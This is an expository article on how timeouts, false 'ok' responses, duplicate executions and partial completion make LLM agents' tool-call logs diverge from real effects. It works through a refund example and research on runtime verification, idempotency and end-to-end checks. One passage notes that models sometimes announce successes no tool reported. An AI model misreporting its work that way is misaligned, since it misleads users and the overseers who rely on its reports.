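# Uncertain outcomes of tool calls: timeouts, false successes and partial completion, and what they do to trace checking

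## What a tool call is and what its record contains

A tool call is a request from a software agent to a program outside it, such as one to look up an order, add a row to a database, send an email or pay out money. Agents that run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, act on the world almost entirely through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, ordinary software sends the request, and the answer is added to the text the model uses to work out its next step. When the tool runs on another company's computer, the answer can be late, wrong or missing, and the agent may not know whether a payment went through. Engineers of distributed systems (programs that run on several computers and exchange messages over a network) have dealt with this problem for decades. It also affects how agents are checked. Researchers now compare the log of an agent's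 tool calls with written rules, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval", but the log records the answers that came back, which may not match what happened.

### From request to log entry

In a tool call that refunds 80 dollars to a customer, the agent's software sends the payment service a request with the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The service receives the request and executes it by finding the order, checking the payment and preparing the transfer. It then commits, which makes the refund permanent, and only afterwards sends an answer. The agent's software logs the answer and passes it to the model. The effect of the call is the change it makes outside the agent, in this case the refund. The return value is what the caller gets back, whether a result, an error or a timeout.

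A tool call takes effect at one end of this path, and the log is kept at the other. Remote procedure calls have been divided this way from the start. In 1984, Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* described how a program could run a procedure on another machine. The caller's machine held the user's program, a "stub" that packed the arguments, and a communications package. On the other machine, a second copy of that package received the message, another stub unpacked it, and the server ran the procedure. The calling program waited until a result packet came back.

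The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, handles tool calls in much the same way. In the message flow in the protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model selects a tool, the client (the program on the model's side) sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, and the server returns the result to the model through the client. The result consists of some content, usually text, and a flag named isError. According to the protocol's C# software kit, the flag is true if the call failed and false if it succeeded, so neither value means that the outcome is unknown.

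The same specification makes the client responsible for logging tool use for audit purposes, so an ordinary log entry records what the client sent and what it received. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that the sender of a request set a time limit and, if neither a success nor an error has come back by then, cancel the request and stop waiting. The client should ignore any answer that arrives later, so even an informative one does not appear in the log. A timeout entry therefore shows what the client sent and that it stopped waiting, but contains no information from the service.

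Even the request recorded in a log entry can differ from what the receiving program got. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows shell commands, which coding agents use to run programs, through five hand-overs between the agent's software and the program that carries out the command. Any hand-over can alter the text. A command that contains console.log("test") may arrive as console.log(test), while the log still shows the quotation marks. To find out what had arrived, Yang and colleagues had to put a stand-in program at the receiving end that reported the text without executing it. In a corpus of 47,828 shell calls from real working sessions, the Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When failures were judged from the logs alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model,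 although the hand-overs had caused more than half of them. The calls came from six developers at one company, all on Windows, which is a narrow basis for the rate. Most of the hand-overs happen within a single computer, so the logged request can differ from the received one even when no network is involved.

Logs also leave out information that would help a reader reconstruct events. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined the recorded runs in AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, three collections that researchers use to test the security of agents. The runs recorded the order of the calls, but no clock times and no structured account of the state of the world before and after a call. Kekatos and colleagues propose a record with twelve fields that include both, and hold that the harness, the program that runs the agent, has every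 field available when it calls a tool. That seems too optimistic for a tool on somebody else's server. The harness can easily note the time, but it can learn the state after a call only by querying the service again, which is another tool call with its own return value.

### Atomic tools

None of this would matter if return values were always right. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give that ideal an exact form. They write a call as four things (a, r, S, S′): the action a that the agent sends, the response r that it gets, and the true state of the world before the call, S, and after it, S′. A tool is atomic if and only if

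r ≡ (S → S′),

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change of state. With an atomic refund tool, "ok" means that the customer's refunds have gone up by 80 dollars and "error" means that they have not changed, and there is no other case.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call this consistent with atomicity in databases, where a transaction either commits completely or leaves no partial effects. Tool atomicity differs in that it concerns whether the effect matches the answer, whereas database atomicity concerns only the effect. A payment service may carry out every refund as an atomic database transaction and still fail to be an atomic tool because the message with the result was lost on the way back. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe this as a separation of two channels: the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, and the response channel, through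 which the agent learns about it.

Agent frameworks tend to assume that tools are atomic, partly because they inherited a form of remote call designed to resemble a local one. Birrell and Nelson wanted distributed programs to be easy to write, so they tried to make remote calls behave as much like local calls as possible. They even set no time limit on a remote call as long as neither machine nor network failed, because local calls have none. They still counted timing and the independent failure of components among the remaining difficulties, and programmers still had to handle reported failures. The form of the local call, a request followed by a response, lasted longer than these cautions. The Model Context Protocol keeps that form but recommends a time limit on every request.

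The agent literature builds on the same form. In ReAct, an influential design for agents, the model alternates between reasoning, acting and observing, and the "observation" is the tool's response. According to Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, Toolformer, a method for training models to use tools, treated the response as a "faithful oracle", and the benchmarks ToolBench and AgentBench rest on the same assumption. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the form in a formal model, representing the tools as a function that takes a call and the current state and returns an output and a new state. Such a function could return an output that misdescribes the new state, but it cannot represent an effect that arrives after the output, because the state changes only in the step that returns the output.

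The assumption is harmless for many purposes. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests whether agents follow prescribed procedures, using eight arithmetic tools that keep no state and always return the same output for the same input, so the return value is all there is to know about a call. The assumption causes problems when it is applied to tools that change things elsewhere.

### Traces and temporal rules

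A trace is the ordered log of an agent's tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez record each call as

cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i),

where nᵢ is the tool's name, aᵢ the arguments, rᵢ the result and i the position in the log, and a trace is the list c₀, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁. The position orders the calls as the agent's software recorded them. It need not match the order in which their effects took place.

Runtime verification is the checking of a system's behaviour while it runs or from its records. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, models an execution as a sequence of events and gives each observer a list of the facts that the observer can see. The observer gets a projection, which is the same sequence with all other facts removed. Suppose a system passes through the events {p}, {p, e}, {r}, where e stands for an error. An observer who can see only p and r gets {p}, {p}, {r}, which is also what the observer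 would get from an error-free run. In a log of tool calls, the commits are hidden in the same way as e. The reader sees requests and return values and has to infer the commits. Several sequences of real effects may be consistent with one trace and with what is known about the tools, and these sequences are the possible histories of the trace.

A temporal rule states the order in which events may or must happen. Researchers mostly write such rules in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators over sequences of states, so that each rule has one exact meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. The rules about refunds and emails below need only three operators.

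- G φ, "always φ": φ holds at this position and at every later one. The survey's example is G(¬auth → ¬access): at every step, if the agent has not authenticated, it does not access the data.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds at this position or at some later one. Elkoussy and Perez write G(search → F cite) for the rule that a citation must follow every search sooner or later.
- P φ, "once in the past φ": φ holds at this position or held at some earlier one. Kekatos and colleagues use this operator for approvals, in rules of the form G(destructive(a) → P approved(a)): whenever the agent does something destructive to an object a, an approval for a has come before.

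Two recorded runs from STAC show how the past operator works. In one, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool that confirms the deletion, and then deletes the record. The checker of Kekatos and colleagues raises no alarm because the confirmation precedes the deletion. In the other, the agent exports data and the log contains no approval, so the checker raises an alarm under the corresponding rule for exports.

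Temporal logic was originally defined for infinite sequences, but logs are finite. In the version for finite traces, "always" means up to the last entry and "eventually" means before the log ends. The type of rule determines when a checker can reach a verdict. A single event can break a rule that something must never happen, so software can block the call before it runs. An "eventually" rule stays undecided as long as another call might satisfy it, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends.

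### The refund example

A customer has returned one item from a 200-dollar order. An agent must refund 80 dollars for that order, once, and then email the customer to confirm it. Its log looks like this:

| Call | Request | Return value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund 80 dollars for the order | timeout |
| 2 | list refunds for the order | empty |
| 3 | refund 80 dollars for the order | ok |
| 4 | email the customer | ok |

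After the timeout, the agent sensibly checked for a refund, found none, and only then repeated the request. The refund tool takes no idempotency key, an identifier that would let the service recognise call 3 as a repeat of call 1. The order cost 200 dollars, so the service also has no reason to reject a second 80-dollar refund as more than the customer paid.

Li (2026) explains in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that a request that times out may never have run, may have committed, or may still be running, so the log is consistent with all three outcomes.

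In history A, the refund in call 1 never ran. The empty list was correct, and call 3 made the only refund, so the customer has received 80 dollars.

In history B, the refund in call 1 committed, but the response was lost and the list returned by call 2 was stale. Some services show a new entry only after a delay, called the visibility lag. If the lag is λ, a query at time t shows only entries committed before t − λ, and the agent sent its query within λ of the refund. Call 3 then made another refund, so the customer has received 160 dollars in total.

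In history C, the refund request from call 1 was still in flight when the agent asked for the list, so the list was empty. The request committed later, perhaps before call 3 or even after the email had gone out. Again, the customer has received 160 dollars.

All three histories assume that both "ok" answers are true and that the network never delivers one request twice. Knowing which history is the real one would take a ledger like the one in Li's test environment, Limbo, which simulates six services and records every committed effect. The agent never sees this ledger, and the grader works from it. The owner of a real payment service has a similar ledger, but someone with only the agent's log does not.

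Two rules apply to the agent's conduct. The single-refund rule allows at most one refund per order. With k and m as numbers for the separate refunds that the service makes, it reads, for every order o and any two different k and m:

G(refunded(o, k) → ¬P refunded(o, m)).

In words: whenever a refund for an order takes effect, no other refund for that order has taken effect before. The refund-before-email rule forbids a confirmation email before a refund has taken effect:

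G(emailed(o) → P refunded(o)),

where refunded(o) is true at the moment when any refund for the order takes effect. In both formulas "refunded" stands for a commit at the payment service, and the log has no column for commits.

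## Why a timeout does not say whether the call took effect

The first entry in the refund log contains a request for 80 dollars and the word "timeout". At least five different sequences of events at the payment service could produce that entry.

| What happened | Refund made when the agent stopped waiting? | Refund made later? |
|---|---|---|
| The network dropped the request | no | no |
| The service crashed before the commit | no | only if it resumes the request after restarting |
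| The service crashed between the commit and the answer | yes | |
| The network dropped the answer or delivered it too late | yes | |
| The request was still waiting or running | no | yes, unless something else goes wrong |

A lost acknowledgement occurs when the service has committed but its answer never reaches the caller. A late commit occurs when a request takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting. The agent receives the same return value in all five cases, so the log fits both a call that took effect and one that did not. The outcome is therefore uncertain.

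A procedure call inside a single program rarely leaves the caller unsure whether it took effect, because a crash usually stops both the caller and the procedure. *Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) traces the difficulty of remote calls to the loss of this property. Either machine can fail while the other keeps running, and the link can break while both run. The caller often cannot tell a broken network from a crashed machine, and Nelson observed that most distributed programs treat the two alike. A very slow machine can look the same.

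Birrell and Nelson's system needed no time limit because the calling machine sent short probe messages during a long call and gave up only when the other machine stopped acknowledging them. The probes showed only that the other machine could still communicate, so if the procedure got stuck, the caller waited forever. An agent that has to finish its work needs a time limit, and the request may still be running when that limit expires.

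An error message from the service is only sometimes better evidence than no reply. A service that rejects a request before starting work on it, for example because a parameter is invalid, has changed nothing. But a service that returns HTTP status 500, the general code for a failure inside a server, may have committed the refund and then failed at a later step, such as preparing the answer. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, advises developers to treat the outcome of a 500 as indeterminate. The commit can also come after the 500, because Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations after an incident, and this can create objects for which the caller has received only an error. A caller that repeats the request with the same idempotency key gets the stored 500 again, even if reconciliation has since created the object.

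### The two generals

Sending more messages does not remove the doubt entirely, and the standard argument for this is the two generals problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at dawn they win, but if only one attacks he loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. General A decides whether the day is right for an attack, and B should attack only if A does.

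Suppose that some plan, a set of rules for sending messengers and attacking, always leads both generals to the same decision, and that they attack at least once under this plan.

1. Of all the occasions on which both attack, take one with the fewest messengers arriving. Suppose that at least one arrived, and that the last to arrive went from A to B.
2. Let the enemy capture that messenger and everyone who sets out after him. A has received exactly the same messages as before, so A still attacks.
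3. The plan always leads to the same decision, so B attacks too, although one messenger fewer has arrived. This contradicts the choice in step 1. If the last messenger went from B to A, the same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged.
4. The fewest possible arrivals must therefore be none: both generals attack on an occasion when no messenger gets through.
5. With no messenger, B cannot tell that occasion from one on which A has decided against an attack. B attacks then as well, alone, and the plan has failed.

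If a channel may drop any message, no protocol can guarantee that both ends reach the same decision by a deadline. Acknowledging the acknowledgement does not help, because the last message is always unconfirmed. Ordinary software has the same problem. In gRPC, a widely used open-source system for remote calls, the client and server each determine independently whether a call succeeded, and their conclusions may differ, according to gRPC's *Core concepts, architecture and lifecycle*.

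The argument still allows one side to be certain. When a true "ok" arrives, the agent has confirmation that the customer has the refund, even though the service has none that its answer got through. The generals can also make disagreement very unlikely by sending a hundred messengers. Most importantly, a service can still make repeats harmless. If it recognises a second copy of a request and answers without paying again, the agent can resend until an answer arrives, and the service can do without confirmation that its last answer got through.

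### What remote calls guarantee

Designers of remote calls could not remove the uncertainty, so they specified how much would remain. Spector (1982), in *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network*, worked out how often an operation runs under each guarantee when packets get lost and machines crash. In the weakest class, which he named "maybe", the operation runs once or not at all, and its result arrives once or not at all. An agent that sends a request with a time limit and no retries can count on little more than this.

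Under an at-least-once guarantee, the caller's software resends the request until it gets an answer, and the service may carry out every copy it receives. In Spector's analysis, the call runs one or more times if packets can be lost, but may not run at all if the service's machine can also crash. Remote calls in Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* work this way, so the guide requires procedures to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a call does no further harm. Looking up an order is idempotent, but an 80-dollar payout is not, because repeating it pays out the money again.

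An at-most-once guarantee adds a way to recognise duplicate calls. Birrell and Nelson gave every call an identifier containing the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number. The receiving machine remembered the latest number for each process and discarded any call whose number was not higher. A normal return meant the procedure had run exactly once, but an exception meant it had run once or not at all, and the caller could not tell which. Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski later used loosely synchronised clocks to build at-most-once calls. Their receiver could detect duplicates without keeping any state for the sender, and the calls had the same overhead as calls without the guarantee.

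This kind of protection covers only the copies that the communications software itself sends. If a program repeats the call after an exception, the new call gets the next sequence number, and the service runs it as a new request. Likewise, if an agent repeats a refund after a timeout, the network software may remove duplicates perfectly and still deliver both refunds, because it treats them as two different calls.

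Programmers expect a local call to execute exactly once, but Nelson pointed out that even local calls lose this guarantee when machines crash. A program that restarts from a saved state repeats the interrupted call and uses the results of the last execution, though earlier attempts may have left side effects. Nelson called this "last-one" semantics. Spector's strongest class guarantees one execution despite lost packets and crashes on either side, but it requires processes that restart by themselves and storage that survives a crash. The caller must also wait until recovery finishes.

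| Guarantee | What an answer tells the caller | What the caller knows without one |
|---|---|---|
| At-least-once | it ran, perhaps several times | it may have run any number of times, or never |
| At-most-once | it ran once | it ran once or not at all |
| Exactly-once, with recovery after crashes | it ran once | it will run once, but may not have run yet |

### Outcomes that look the same

Li gives the idea of indistinguishable outcomes an exact form. A write request r has a hidden outcome state: absent (it never runs), committed, late, partial or duplicated. The agent observes a response o and whatever it later reads from the service. Two states s and s′ are observation-equivalent for o if

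P(o | s) = P(o | s′)

and if every read made before the effect of r becomes visible returns the same result in both. For a timeout, the states absent, committed and late are observation-equivalent. The condition on reads limits the equivalence in time. Once a committed refund appears in the list, the agent can distinguish "committed" from "absent". In the late state nobody has told the agent when that moment will come.

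Equal probabilities are a strong requirement. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | o) / P(s′ | o) = [P(o | s) / P(o | s′)] × [P(s) / P(s′)],

so with equal probabilities the response leaves the odds exactly where they were. Li could arrange this in a simulator, where the responses are identical to the last byte and the clock advances by the same amount. Agents took the same first action after the timeout in 87% of 136 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the write had committed. Two runs of one and the same world agreed in 82% of 272 pairs, so the agents had evidently picked up no hint. Real services are less tidy. If timeouts at a certain service mostly come from slow requests and hardly ever from lost ones, a timeout there makes a late commit more likely. It still excludes nothing as long as each state can produce it, and the possible histories of a trace depend only on what the record excludes.

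### Why checking cannot always settle the matter

After a timeout, the natural approach is to query whether the write took effect and repeat it if the effect is missing. Li proves that no refinement of this approach is safe if the write has no idempotency key and the original request may commit arbitrarily late.

Suppose the refund request times out at 12:00, and a new refund takes two minutes to appear in the list (the visibility lag λ). The agent checks the list at 12:01 and 12:05, and if it finds no refund either time, it immediately repeats the request. If the original request never ran, this policy always gets the customer the money within a time T, here ten minutes.

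In the lost-request world, the network dropped the original request, so both lists come back empty. The agent repeats the request at 12:05, and the customer receives 80 dollars. Any policy that completes the task in this world has to repeat the request before 12:10, since nothing else can produce the refund.

In the late-commit world, the original request is waiting in a queue and will commit at 12:13. Both lists are empty too, because nothing has committed yet. The agent has received the same answers as in the lost-request world, and its actions depend only on what it has observed, so it repeats the refund at 12:05. The original commits at 12:13, and the customer has 160 dollars.

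Adding checks or lengthening T changes the numbers in the example but does not rule out a duplicate. Li's proposition covers every policy that acts on observations alone. If the policy completes the task in the lost-request world within T with probability one, then for every delay δ > T + λ between timeout and commit it produces a duplicate with probability one. In the example, T + λ is twelve minutes and δ is thirteen. The proof also works under the weaker condition δ + λ > T, because the two worlds look the same until the late refund becomes visible, at δ + λ after the timeout. A delay of just over eight minutes would therefore be enough to cause a duplicate if the agent waited until 12:10 to retry. The lag in the list means that a shorter delay is enough to cause a duplicate.

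The agent fails even if every message after the timeout arrives promptly and every list is correct and complete (λ = 0), because a list of committed refunds does not include a request that has yet to commit. The proof therefore does not depend on the Two Generals problem.

The result's practical importance depends on its assumptions, and the assumption of unlimited delay is the most open to challenge. If a service never carries out a request more than Δ after receiving it, the agent can wait Δ + λ, read once, and know whether the call took effect. Li notes that few services document such a bound. The result also assumes that reads show only committed effects. A status query that could also return "still pending" would distinguish the two worlds at 12:01.

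An agent can drop the requirement to complete the task with certainty, but by the same reasoning it can then avoid duplicates only by leaving some customers unpaid. As long as lost requests and late commits look the same to the agent, a policy that repeats the refund in seven out of ten lost-request cases also repeats it in seven out of ten late-commit cases. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because the customer was still charged twice. Somebody who cares only about the final balance might accept a repeat followed by a correction. That works for payments if the agent, or a successor, is still watching when the late refund arrives, but it does not work for an email.

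Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn the same reasoning into a test for a single decision. Let W(o, c) be the set of worlds that fit the observation o and the service's contract c, meaning what the service promises about its behaviour. A repeat is justified if a valid key protects it, or if

for every w in W(o, c): the original attempt has ended in w and had no effect in w.

After the refund log returns an empty list, W, the set of histories that fit both the observation and the contract, contains A, B and C. An unprotected repeat meets the condition only in A, because the refund has already committed in B and is still in flight in C. The condition must hold for every history in W, so the repeat is unjustified even if A turns out to be the real history and the customer receives the right amount. If no history fits both the observation and the contract, W is empty and the condition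 is trivially true, which would permit any action. Liu and colleagues therefore require the caller to reject the contradiction.

### Documented unknown results

Production software interfaces account for this uncertainty. When a time limit expires in gRPC, the client gets DEADLINE_EXCEEDED. gRPC's *Status Codes* warns that an operation that changes the state of a system may return this code even if it completed successfully. The code UNAVAILABLE usually indicates a temporary fault that a retry will get past, but the same page adds that retrying a non-idempotent operation is not always safe.

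Databases also have error codes for an unknown outcome. PostgreSQL lists 08007, transaction_resolution_unknown, among its connection errors. CockroachDB, a database spread over several machines, reports "result is ambiguous" with the code 40003, statement_completion_unknown. Its maker, Cockroach Labs, says any database can produce such errors, but CockroachDB does so somewhat more often because a failure between its own machines can also cause them. Only the last statement of a transaction, usually the COMMIT, and statements outside a transaction can have an ambiguous result. If the connection drops before the transaction has tried to commit, the database will certainly abort it. For transactions that cannot safely run twice, Cockroach Labs leaves developers to decide whether applying the change twice would be worse than returning an error to the user.

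FoundationDB, another distributed database, distinguishes two errors that leave a commit's outcome uncertain, and the assumption of unlimited delay fails for one of them. According to FoundationDB's *Developer Guide*, commit_unknown_result occurs when the client loses its connection to the process handling the commit, or when that process fails. The database guarantees that the transaction is no longer in flight, so a correct read after this error shows whether it committed. The error transaction_timed_out has no such guarantee. If the commit request had already been sent, the transaction may still commit later and race with a repeat, so the guide advises shutting the client down.

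| Return value | May have committed already | May still commit later |
|---|---|---|
| FoundationDB: not_committed | no | no |
| FoundationDB: commit_unknown_result | yes | no |
| FoundationDB: transaction_timed_out | yes | yes |
| CockroachDB: 40003 | yes | not stated |
| gRPC: DEADLINE_EXCEEDED | yes | not stated |
| Stripe: HTTP 500 | yes | yes, through reconciliation |

Software between the database and the caller can try to determine whether the call took effect before reporting an error. *Class TransactionCommitAmbiguousException* describes how transaction software from the database maker Couchbase tries to resolve the ambiguity until the transaction expires, and only then raises an error. A cleanup process later completes the transaction if it had committed and rolls it back if it had not.

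An agent sees these distinctions only if the tool passes them on. The Model Context Protocol's error flag has the same value for not_committed and commit_unknown_result, so the tool's author must put the difference in the accompanying text. A tool may also hide the uncertainty. FoundationDB's standard retry loop tries again after commit_unknown_result. FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency* gives the example of a transaction that adds one to a counter. If the first attempt did commit, the loop adds one again, and a tool built on it would return "ok" for a single call that raised the counter by two.

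## Calls reported as successful that did not do what was asked

A silent failure is a call that reports success although the requested effect did not occur, or did not occur as requested. Unlike a timeout, it does not alert the agent to a gap in what it knows. The refund log ends with two successes, one for the second refund request and one for the email, and in histories A, B and C both reports are true. If the payment service returned "ok" for the second request but never paid out the refund, the customer has an email about money that will not arrive.

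### The return value as a claim

It helps to treat a return value as a claim whose reliability depends on which program produced it, which event it describes, what time it refers to, and what evidence it is based on. For the "ok" in call 3 of the refund log, these details might be as follows.

- The program is the refund tool, a wrapper that turns the agent's call into a request to the payment service and turns the response into text for the model. The wrapper has only the response to go on, so its "ok" is second-hand.
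- The event could be the acceptance of the request, the creation of a refund record, or the arrival of 80 dollars in the customer's account.
- The time is the moment when the service composed its response. A card refund can take days to reach the customer, and the customer's bank can still turn it down.
- The evidence may be a refund number from the service's database, or merely the fact that the wrapper ran to its end without an exception, the signal by which a program reports an error.

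A false success can arise even if every program along the way returned something defensible, because each may hand on a slightly stronger claim than the one it received. The service reports that the refund is in its queue, the wrapper shortens this to "ok", and the model writes to the customer that the money has gone out. (Models also announce success that no tool has reported, which belongs with their behaviour after uncertain results.)

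### What "ok" can mean

| "ok" may mean | State of the request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| received | a program has the request | it may refuse or drop it |
| queued | the request is on a list of work to do | the work may fail or never start |
| committed | the service has made the change in its own records | a crash may erase it if it was only in memory |
| stored durably | the change survives a crash | the next system may never receive it |
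| delivered | the recipient's system has it | the recipient may reject or never see it |
| effective for the user | the customer can spend the money | |

This order is typical, but services differ. A careful mail server, for instance, stores a message durably before acknowledging it.

The HTTP standard defines status 202, "Accepted", for a request that the server has received but not finished processing, and may still decline to carry out. HTTP has no way to send a second status for the same request later, so the caller must ask again or be notified some other way. A wrapper that treats every code from 200 to 299 as success returns "ok" for a refund that has only been accepted, just as it does for one that is finished.

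Email works similarly. When a mail server answers "250 OK" to a message, it becomes responsible for delivering the message, passing it on, or notifying the sender of a failure. Servers commonly keep trying for four or five days before they give up. The failure notice then goes to the sender's return address, long after an agent has logged "ok" and finished its work. The email in call 4 may therefore never have reached the customer, and the trace would not show it.

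A file write can report success before the data has reached the disk. On Linux, the write call normally copies the data into memory and returns, and according to the system's manual, a successful return does not guarantee that the data is on disk. To be sure, the program has to call fsync as well and wait for it to finish. A coding agent that reads the file back will find the new text, because the read also comes from memory, but a power cut a second later can still erase it. Databases can also report success early. PostgreSQL normally waits for the disk before it reports a commit, but an administrator can turn off the wait to gain speed, and a crash may then erase transactions already reported as committed.

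Sometimes the response contains an error message that the wrapper never reads. Amazon S3, a file storage service, can copy a file it already holds. If an error occurs during the copy, S3 puts the error in the body of a response whose status is 200, HTTP's general code for success. Amazon documents that developers who call the interface directly must parse the body. A wrapper that checks only the status will report "ok" even though the copy failed.

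This kind of mismatch occurs in ordinary traffic. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran an automatic checker over 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. It flagged 0.80% of them, including HTTP errors inside responses that the transport layer had marked as successful. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not confirm each flag by hand, so the figure is not a failure rate.

A database update can succeed without changing anything. Suppose an agent asks PostgreSQL to mark an order as refunded but mistypes the order number, and no row matches. PostgreSQL returns "UPDATE 0", which is not an error. The count shows that no row was updated, but a wrapper that reports "ok" unless an exception occurs discards it. In MySQL, the count can also be ambiguous. By default it includes only rows whose values changed, so a zero can mean either that the order doesn't exist or that it was already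 marked as refunded.

Programs can also discard an error. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, analysed 22 silent incidents from eight weeks of running a personal assistant built on language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs. One function summarised a daily audit by counting the checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the function skipped them, and the audit printed "all invariants hold" despite the crashed checks. In a later case, 67 checks had their code in a field that the audit program did not read. For months, the program executed an empty string for each one and recorded a pass. Wu found this only by deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass anyway. A helper program installed scheduled jobs without reading the installer's exit code, which reports whether a program succeeded, and showed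 a green tick for an installation that the system had rejected.

Wu's incidents also include a failure between "delivered" and "effective". The assistant had saved notes in a file, and the model did not know that the filename had a special meaning for the surrounding software. From then on, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed token whenever nothing needed attention, and a gateway stripped that token from outgoing messages. The user received no replies for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

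### Acknowledgements from the far end

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that only the application at the far end can give the sender a useful acknowledgement, either "I did it" or "I didn't". The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a short packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the destination machine. Applications never found this packet very helpful, because a sender wants to know whether the destination acted on the message, and a great deal can go wrong between delivery and action.

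Some functions can be completely and correctly implemented only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. Saltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a file transfer from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return wrong data, software or hardware on either side may corrupt the file while copying it, the network may lose or repeat packets, and either machine may crash halfway. One could protect each step separately or check the result once at the end. In the end check, the program at B reads the finished file back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) and sends it to A, where the program compares it with the checksum of the original.

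Once that check exists, a network that guarantees reliable transmission adds nothing to the correctness of the result. It removes one threat among several and makes retries rarer, which may still be worthwhile. At MIT, programmers relied on a network that checksummed packets on every hop between gateways. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between internal buffers, where no checksum applied. The fault corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

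The four questions also apply to the checksum from B. The program at B is making a claim about the copy on B's disk at the moment of reading. If B's operating system serves the read from memory, as Linux may, the checksum matches even though the copy has not reached the disk. The disk may also fail an hour later. An end-to-end check therefore gives the caller another claim, and the caller needs a reason to believe it more than the first.

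Comparing a file's checksum at both ends of a transfer gives strong evidence that the file arrived intact. The comparison catches faults that no designer anticipated, provided that they change the file. A match is also unlikely to happen by accident, because a randomly damaged file matches a 32-bit checksum only about once in four billion times. By Bayes' rule, an answer is strong evidence only if it is much more likely when the effect occurred than when it did not. A wrapper that returns "ok" whenever it reaches its last line does so whether or not the effect occurred, so its answer is weak evidence. For a refund, the counterpart of a checksum is an answer that the tool could hardly give unless the refund had happened, such as a refund number together with the order and amount as the service has stored them.

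A check is also of little use if it relies on the component that the caller has reason to doubt. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, stresses trust as a criterion for deciding whether a function belongs at the endpoints or between them. An agent that suspects a fault in the payment service's wrapper learns little from a second query through the same wrapper, because one bug could make both responses wrong.

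Saltzer and colleagues add that designers must take care to identify the right ends. In a live telephone call over a data network, the ends are two people, who cope well with a short gap but badly with delay. If the same network carries a voice message for later listening, accuracy matters more, because the listener cannot ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. For the refund, the far end might be the payment service's ledger or the customer's bank account, and a check against the ledger would miss a payout that the bank refused. The customer is the most complete check, but a slow one. In Wu's corpus, people reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so the 70% does not apply to failures in general. The failures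 went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

### Two executions behind one acknowledgement

A call correctly reported as successful may have been carried out more than once. Some networks resend a message after an internal timeout, and the message then arrives twice. If the payment service carries out both copies of call 3 and only one answer gets back, the log shows one request and one "ok", but the customer has received 160 dollars. The agent has made no mistake, and because a refund did take place and was reported, it has no reason to look further.

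Communications software can filter out duplicate requests, as Birrell and Nelson's did, but it can't catch duplicates created after it hands a request over. For example, a payment service may then put the request in an internal queue that resends unfinished work, which can create more duplicates. Saltzer and colleagues argue that the filter belongs in the application, which needs one anyway for the requests it repeats itself. That filter will also catch duplicates created by the network.

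SWALLOW, a distributed storage system, handled duplicate requests at its endpoints. Each write named the object and the version to be written, so the storage server could recognise a second copy. A repeated read only produced an extra response, which the reader could discard. The network did not suppress duplicates or send delivery acknowledgements, and leaving out the acknowledgements halved the number of messages. The refund request has no idempotency key or comparable identifier that would let its recipient recognise a second copy.

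### Experiments with wrong results

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice faulty tool calls in simulated environments such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. A layer between the agent and its tools caused at most one fault per run. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that seemed to have been renamed. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the layer altered the result while keeping its form. It changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an element from a list, or replaced a field. Six models worked through 24 tasks in 1,920 trials, including runs without a fault. Another model judged, from what the agent wrote next, whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

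| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| an explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| a well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| a correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The bottom row shows that agents voiced some doubt about 26.8% of correct results, so part of the 58.8% is not detection. If they voiced unprompted doubts about altered values at the same rate, they caught (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of those values. The same correction for explicit errors gives 88%. The three faults with error messages required different next steps, but agents noticed them at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. Kraishan concludes that agents respond much more to the error channel than to the content.

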